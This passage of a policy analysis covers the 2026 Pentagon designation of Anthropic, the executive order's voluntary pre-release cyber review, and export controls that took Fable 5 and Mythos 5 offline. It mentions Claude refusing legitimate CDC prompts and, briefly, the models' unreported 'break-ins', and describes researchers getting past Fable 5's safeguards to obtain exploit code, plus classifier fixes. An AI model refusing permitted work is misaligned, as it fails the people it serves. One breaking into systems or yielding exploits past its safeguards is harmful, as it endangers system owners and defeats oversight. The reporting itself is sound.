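The section 4713 designation stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on all commercial dealings. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June (MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Michael said in September, after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

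### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier's executives should not be able to forbid a military operation that the law permits. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a veto creates for the military. For example, a commander under attack might not have time to ask for permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

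This is a good argument for not buying Claude. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The Pentagon needs a further argument to justify an exclusion that reaches other companies. Its lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Claude inside a subcontractor's product, where it could arrive without the Pentagon having chosen it. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules on subcontractors seemed able to handle it. Even if she was wrong, the lawyers' argument would justify keeping Claude out of military products, but not stopping a defence contractor from using it to serve an airline.

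Anthropic's case rests on a seller's freedom to refuse some uses of its product and on the law's purpose. When the Pentagon issued instructions in 2012 for the law that became section 3252, it described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Unlike a saboteur, Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract, and the Pentagon had worked with them for about two years. The government's conduct also undermines the claim that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after he had called the company hostile.

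Anthropic's case is weakest on accidents. A model trained to avoid certain tasks may refuse a legitimate one at a bad moment, even if nobody at the company intends it to. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and it makes separate models for national security work. Katsas's worry about overly constrained models may partly concern failures of this kind. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer that trains safeguards into its models, including the ones the Pentagon signed with instead.

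On the public evidence, the Pentagon had a defensible reason to stop buying from Anthropic but a poor one for treating it as a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit has nevertheless allowed both, though the full court could still intervene. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company that refuses a contract term now has to consider whether the Pentagon will treat the refusal as a security risk.

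### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon got more from Anthropic by negotiating than by threatening it. Before Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions. After the deadline and the designation, the company lost defence work but kept the last two.

The Pentagon also found it hard to give up Anthropic's products. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was soon using it. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. They may instead have worried about the company but thought the model too useful to refuse. Either way, a customer that badly needs a product can't credibly threaten to stop using it. The Pentagon's position has probably improved since, because by December OpenAI also had models that could take over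 a hardened practice network.

The effect on other companies could be larger, but it is harder to measure, because if some now give way without arguing, the public may never hear about it. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so the designation can't explain that decision. OpenAI and Google may have wanted the work on those terms anyway. But a developer negotiating today knows what happened to Anthropic, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

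A designation that survives every appeal lets the Pentagon restrict what its own staff and contractors use. Even then, the Pentagon can't make a developer show officials an unreleased cyber-capable model, delay its launch or let them choose who else gets access.

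## The June 2026 executive order and its 30-day review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show officials an unreleased model, wait while they examine it, and let the government help choose its first users. The Pentagon cannot make developers do any of this. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up this review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to lead the work, consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department, among others.

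### What section 3 provides

Under subsection (a) of the text published by the White House, the agencies must create a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order does not let any of them overrule the NSA director. It does not list the Commerce Department among those to be consulted, although CAISI is part of the department.

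Subsection (b) lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal. It also does not let the director demand a model, so the NSA can't run the benchmark on an unreleased closed model until the developer agrees.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, though three days would also fit the order's wording. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which the order leaves for the agencies to work out. These conditions matter because a thief who copied the model's weights during the review could run it without safeguards, and an official who had examined three rival companies' models might later go to work for one of them. The conditions on use could also settle whether the NSA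 may use a model it received for evaluation to search for weaknesses in foreign networks, which the order does not address.

The developer can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early. The order says this should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2(c) tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so these organisations are presumably candidates. The order does not say what happens if the two sides disagree about a partner. A developer can refuse to supply an organisation that officials have suggested. Nothing in section 3 stops it from supplying one they have rejected, though it might worry about how they would react.

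OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, before the review had been set up, shows how hard it is to tell whether the company or the government chose a model's first users. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to a company statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This could mean that OpenAI sent officials a list, but *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reported that officials had to approve users one by one.

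Neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them were public by September, as Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing the government for records about the review, pointed out in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, and the developer would have to cooperate. Still, published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot.

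### When the 30 days begin

Under the order, the government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, one that gets the model first. The public gets it later, and the order does not say how much later. People often describe the 30 days as coming right before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does.

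Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron in early 2027. It follows section 3 at every step and offers the full 30 days:

| Date | Step | Who can say no under section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Late in training, the developer asks whether Heron is covered | The developer, by not asking |
| 22 February | The NSA director decides that it is | The director. The officials consulted can object but have no veto, and the developer has no appeal |
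| 1 March | The government gets access | The developer, which can refuse or offer fewer days |
| During March | The two sides choose trusted partners | Either side can object to a name, but the order has no way of settling a dispute |
| 31 March | The trusted partners get Heron | The developer. Officials can ask it to wait |
| 12 May | The public gets Heron | The developer. Officials can again ask it to wait |

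The government gets Heron 30 days before any other partner and 72 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government would get access on 12 April, 12 days after the other partners. That would be a poor way to catch a dangerous model, because access can also leak during a limited release, as it did with Mythos Preview.

The correct reading also means that a covered model can take much longer than 30 days to reach the public. In the example, the developer chooses to wait the six weeks between 31 March and 12 May, but officials could ask for a longer wait, and section 3 does not limit the length of this stage. For GPT-5.6, it lasted 13 days, from the limited preview on 26 June to general release on 9 July. The order does not say when the 30 days should end if a developer plans no early access for partners, but presumably they would end at public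 release.

### What "voluntary" means

Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they could still restrict a model if another law gives them the power to.

Section 5 preserves those other powers by stating that the order does not affect any authority the law gives to a department or agency. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or treated the review as compulsory, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. The developer would have to show that they had broken some other law.

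The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of section 3(c). They did not contradict the section's wording, because the department relied on a separate power that section 5 had left alone. But the think tank has a point about the impression the White House gave, because the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* highlighted the clause against licensing and did not mention section 5.

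Both provisions of section 5 are standard in executive orders, so it would be a mistake to read the section as a trap. But they allow the administration to accurately call the review voluntary and still restrict a model by other means. Some critics say this amounts to a licensing system. Whether they are right depends on how free companies are in practice to refuse.

### From 90 days to 30

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*. The final order is close to this idea. Axios also reported a separate plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order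 has no such requirement.

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but called off the signing on the day. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed that draft in full. It would have given the government up to 90 days, but its section 3 was otherwise almost identical to the final one and already contained the clause against licensing. As in the final order, the review period came before release to "other trusted partners".

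Press reports gave two explanations for the change of plan. One was that some chief executives could not attend the signing and would have sent more junior people, although *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) describes tech leaders as already assembled at the White House. The other was that David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

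The main change was to cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, which fits the objection about delay best. The revision added nothing new to address the worry that the system would become compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had pushed in the other direction, urging Trump to sign the order and asking for more oversight of potentially dangerous models.

Officials were still discussing the order's legal basis shortly before the signing. The government's list of records withheld from Protect Democracy includes a seven-page draft order dated 24 May. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list describes this draft as containing discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, about authorities.

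### The August framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, producing a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The three companies asked for and got the freedom to keep A/B testing during development without government interference, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Depending on what the concession covers, some ordinary users could be trying a version of a model while officials are still reviewing it.

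On 4 August the White House presented the framework to staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they have been working largely from memory. Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about this meeting.

People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. This excludes open-weight models. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source told Axios that the government was basically saying to companies, "you know what I mean". The vagueness is odd because the order bases the decision about which models are covered on a measured threshold of hacking ability.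 The classified benchmark may supply the missing definition, but some of the people briefed came away without one.

Several other points have emerged:

- Companies should submit models that are as close to public release as possible. This stops officials from wasting time on an early version that will change, but a problem found just before launch is expensive to fix. The order, by contrast, lets developers ask about models still under development.
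- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.
- "Employees" would have limited access to a model during that time. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a striking concession, because labs use unreleased models in their own work. If it refers to government staff, it is an ordinary precaution.
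- Officials from various agencies carry out the review. Gao reported that no one person was in charge of dealing with companies, and that the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading the work together.
- The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly when a model causes harm before its release.

In September, a month after the meeting, Axios's sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. A White House official said work with the industry on implementation was continuing. Some people at the meeting had complained to the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that they had received little guidance, while others thought the framework was vague because it would have to change with the technology.

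### Attempts to see the text

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. An official told Axios in early August that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Semafor reported that officials also told companies they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

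The secrecy makes it harder for the review to work as a voluntary system, because a company can't sensibly volunteer for terms it hasn't seen. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would therefore not take part. Those firms were generally the smaller and open-source ones, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). These firms also worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

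Politicians and campaigners from both sides have asked for the text. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter of 9 September with 28 signatories, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the text, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review.

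Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, Bot Mutiny reported. The government withheld the framework under three of the act's exemptions, which protect classified information (exemption 1), information that another law requires the government to keep secret (exemption 3), and privileged material such as internal deliberations (exemption 5).

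This reply seems to conflict with what the official said in August. If the framework was unclassified then, exemption 1 should not apply, unless someone has since classified part of it or the official spoke imprecisely. Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished document that officials have shown to more than ten companies. The government might have a good explanation, but the descriptions in its list are too short to tell. It does not appear to have published the framework since.

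### Should the threshold be secret?

The case for classifying the benchmark is much stronger than the case for hiding the framework. Campus Technology points out that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their tools. The tests could also show foreign governments which techniques the NSA considers difficult or important. And a published test loses its value if developers train their models on it, deliberately or not, because a high score may then reflect practice on those tasks.

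The disadvantage is that a developer can't tell for itself whether its model is covered. It may be able to compare the model with others on public tests, but it doesn't know which score matters to the NSA. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

A developer that asks about a model that turns out not to be covered loses some time and tells the government about an unreleased product. Launching a covered model without asking could do the developer far more harm, because officials may be alarmed and use their other powers, as they had with Anthropic in June. A cautious developer will therefore ask about any model that might qualify, so keeping the threshold secret probably brings the government more models than publishing it would. Large labs can handle this process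 more easily than small ones because they already have security teams and contacts in Washington.

The order allows officials to reduce the problem by sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House's fact sheet goes further and states that "industry may assess their models" against the benchmark. If the NSA let companies run the tests themselves, they could learn how their models perform without handing them over. They would presumably need staff with security clearances and a secure place to run the tests, which would again favour the large labs.

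Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, but the government could probably be a little more open about the threshold too. Britain's AISI describes its practice networks in general terms and publishes how models perform on them without giving away the solutions. The NSA could similarly keep its tasks secret but publish a rough guide, for example by asking to hear about any model that can take over a defended company network without human help. Developers would still have to ask about borderline cases, but most would know whether their model was one.

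### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the framework. According to Axios, it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk, which made it an obvious candidate for review. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, 30 days after the White House meeting where officials presented the framework. A full 30-day review would have had to begin by the day of that meeting, or earlier if other trusted partners were to get the model before the public. Officials therefore had less than the maximum 30 days, started before the companies had seen the final text, or did not review the model under the framework at all. The last seems unlikely, because OpenAI had let the government influence the launch of GPT-5.6 before the framework existed.

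The later models came out when the framework was at least two months old, so each could have had a full review. In late October, Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, as the order envisages. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations on the same day, 9 November. The company reviews applications for its highest tier of access with the US government, which looks like the joint selection of trusted partners in section 3, although Anthropic's published rules do not describe it that way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November.

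These launch dates do not show how long officials had the models beforehand. The NSA has reportedly worked on unreleased models, so the government probably reviewed at least some of these. It is harder to say how long a review took or whether it changed anything about a release. The government could publish the start and end dates of each completed review without revealing anything about the benchmark, which would let outsiders check whether officials were keeping to the 30-day limit.

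## Export controls as a means of shutting a model off

Unlike the June order's review, which a developer can decline, an export licence requirement is mandatory. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its first Mythos 5 customers waited two weeks to get the model back, and the public waited 19 days for Fable 5. The department had shown that a licence requirement could take a closed model off the market, though using one this way may not have been lawful.

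### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Normally the department publishes a rule listing the item, which any exporter can look up. Section 4817 of the Act also lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

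The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The department cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations to Anthropic. That rule applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. The government does not publish "is informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent them fairly regularly to American chip companies to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers, and a broader public restriction often follows.

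A letter is also quick to issue. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place in Anthropic's case, S&P Global (2026) reported.

A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to France. The Anthropic letter covered deemed exports as well as supply to other countries, according to Cyber Security News, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The regulations normally exempt permanent residents, but a *New York Times* report described the restrictions as covering foreigners with green cards (The Philadelphia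 Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026)). Either the letter went further than usual or the report was mistaken on this point.

### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody had objected. The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and found no significant concerns, according to the *Times*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, although the June order gave officials no formal power to approve one.

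On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had already notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the finding during a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have reported the problem simply to hurt Anthropic.

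The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on the morning of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat until it received the ultimatum. Officials phoned at about 1 p.m. (1:15, according to the *Times*) and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic asked what exactly the threat was and argued that the problem was minor.

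The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than two hours after the deadline. It took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The 90 minutes' notice had come only in the phone call. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### How a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

The letter allowed an American in Ohio to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not distinguish that person from a Canadian living next door. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A payment card or billing address may show where customers live, but not their citizenship.

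Business customers were an even harder problem. A bank might have employees of a dozen nationalities using one account, along with software that sends requests to the model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that businesses might have to check every internal tool, agent and system that could pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Anthropic couldn't do this for all its customers in one evening, and it faced criminal penalties if it made a mistake.

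The shutdown therefore depended on Anthropic not knowing its users' nationalities. If it had already checked everyone's passport, the same letter would have left Americans with access, including any who were criminals. Developers now verify the identity of many customers who want help with security work, so a future letter might cut off fewer people.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Officials gave reporters other reasons. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive,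 Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the *Times* that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

Trust between Anthropic and the administration was already low. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns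 about Chinese access* also linked the controls to suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how.

The *Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The *Times*' sources said that NSA officials took no part in Friday's decision. Both reports could be true, and together they suggest that the Amazon report gave the administration an opportunity to impose controls that some officials already wanted. If those officials were mainly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed their concern.

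Kessler told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. But the department's tests before the launch had reportedly found nothing alarming. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. CAISI must have done some work, because Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards. Kessler may have been referring to an unpublished assessment, but little public evidence supports his account.

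### Anthropic's comparison with other models

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including GPT-5.4 and the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the report had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

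Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but others had reached similar conclusions. Several officials told the *Times* that an Amazon document about the problem was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic had shown the research to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained.

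The administration was comparing what whole models could do, while Anthropic was comparing what people had obtained from Fable 5 by getting past its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. Even if other models could produce what people had obtained from Fable 5, the government would still have reason to ask whether the same bypass could unlock more dangerous capabilities.

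Anthropic had fairly good evidence on that question. In the weeks before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company also acknowledged that someone would probably find one eventually. A cautious official could reasonably have asked for better monitoring or a quick repair, but the reported flaw was a weak reason for withdrawing the model from everyone.

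### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department then loosened the controls in two steps:

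| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Goes to a small group of Glasswing partners | Goes on general release |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it for everyone | Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick clears it for more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff | Still off |
| 30 June | Lutnick ends the licence requirement | Lutnick ends the licence requirement |
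| 1 July | Access restored, but Anthropic is still working with officials on widening it to other Glasswing partners | Back on sale worldwide |

The institutions cleared on 26 June included government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter of 30 June stated that a licence was "no longer required" for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic could then legally have given Mythos 5 to all its Glasswing partners, but it continued to coordinate with the government about most of them, so officials still had a say in who got the model.

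As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which is not Anthropic's figure.) In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

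This figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and it understates the odds for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic would also be more likely to notice so many attempts. Officials reportedly insisted at first on safeguards that nobody could get past. Many security experts think no developer can build these, and the government accepted weaker ones.

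The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix may have made little difference to what an attacker could get from Anthropic.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers approved of the old safeguards, which had supposedly justified the shutdown. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that the model needed the government's permission, although an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models.

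### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic also made commitments to the government that went well beyond repairing one flaw. They cover much more than the review in section 3 of the June order:

| | Section 3 of the June order | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability | Those that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security |
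| Access before release | Up to 30 days | "Expanded early access", with no stated length |
| Safeguards | No specific request to test them | Officials can test them before broad release, and test new ones later |
| After release | No reporting | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Help for the government | None specified | Staff to work beside government testers, joint research teams and a significant amount of computing power |

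The reporting promise may be the most useful to officials. They can't learn from a review before launch what customers will do with a model six months later, but the developer may see an attack as it happens. Anthropic also promised to take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

The export controls probably prompted some of Anthropic's disclosure. The company offered much of it while its best product was off the market, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that continued hostility could also have interfered with its plans to sell shares to the public. But some of the disclosure would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had been testing models with the government for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks working with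 officials on the approach behind the June order.

The published commitments also have no deadlines or penalties, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant". They cover misuse by customers more clearly than misbehaviour by the models. For example, when Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins a month after making the commitments, its account did not mention telling any government agency. Not telling one would not necessarily break the commitments, but officials would presumably have wanted to know.

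### Criticism from former officials and defenders

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He wrote that the Biden administration's proposed AI rules had been flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also complained that the bureau that had stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China. Chris McGuire, a technology official under Biden, made the same comparison in the *Times*. He called it "absurd" that American policy now allowed chip exports to China but kept Canadian green card holders in the United States away from the leading models.

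Security specialists objected for a different reason. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Newsday reported that the signatories called Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also wrote that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so it was dangerous to take tools from defenders without a good reason.

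These arguments are slightly in tension. If Mythos 5 was not uniquely good, defenders could manage without it for a few weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The letter is more persuasive about precedent. It is hard for a classifier to distinguish finding a flaw to fix it from finding one to exploit it. A developer that risks a shutdown whenever its model helps find flaws will block more of the work that defenders need, as Anthropic's new classifier did.

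Peter Girnus, a security researcher, criticized Anthropic, saying that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. It also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

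### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives the answer in Canada, but not the model's weights. For years, the Commerce Department had not treated this kind of remote use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on and which were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have it.

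The government's practical argument is reasonable, because a foreign spy who gets a working exploit from a hosted model benefits from it whether or not the weights leave the country. That is a good reason for Congress to pass the bill, but it doesn't show that the 2018 Act already covers remote use.

The letter's worldwide scope is another weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the military intelligence rule names particular countries, and the department used it to restrict users in every country. A letter limited to China and Russia would have been easier to defend but would have achieved little, since Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios.

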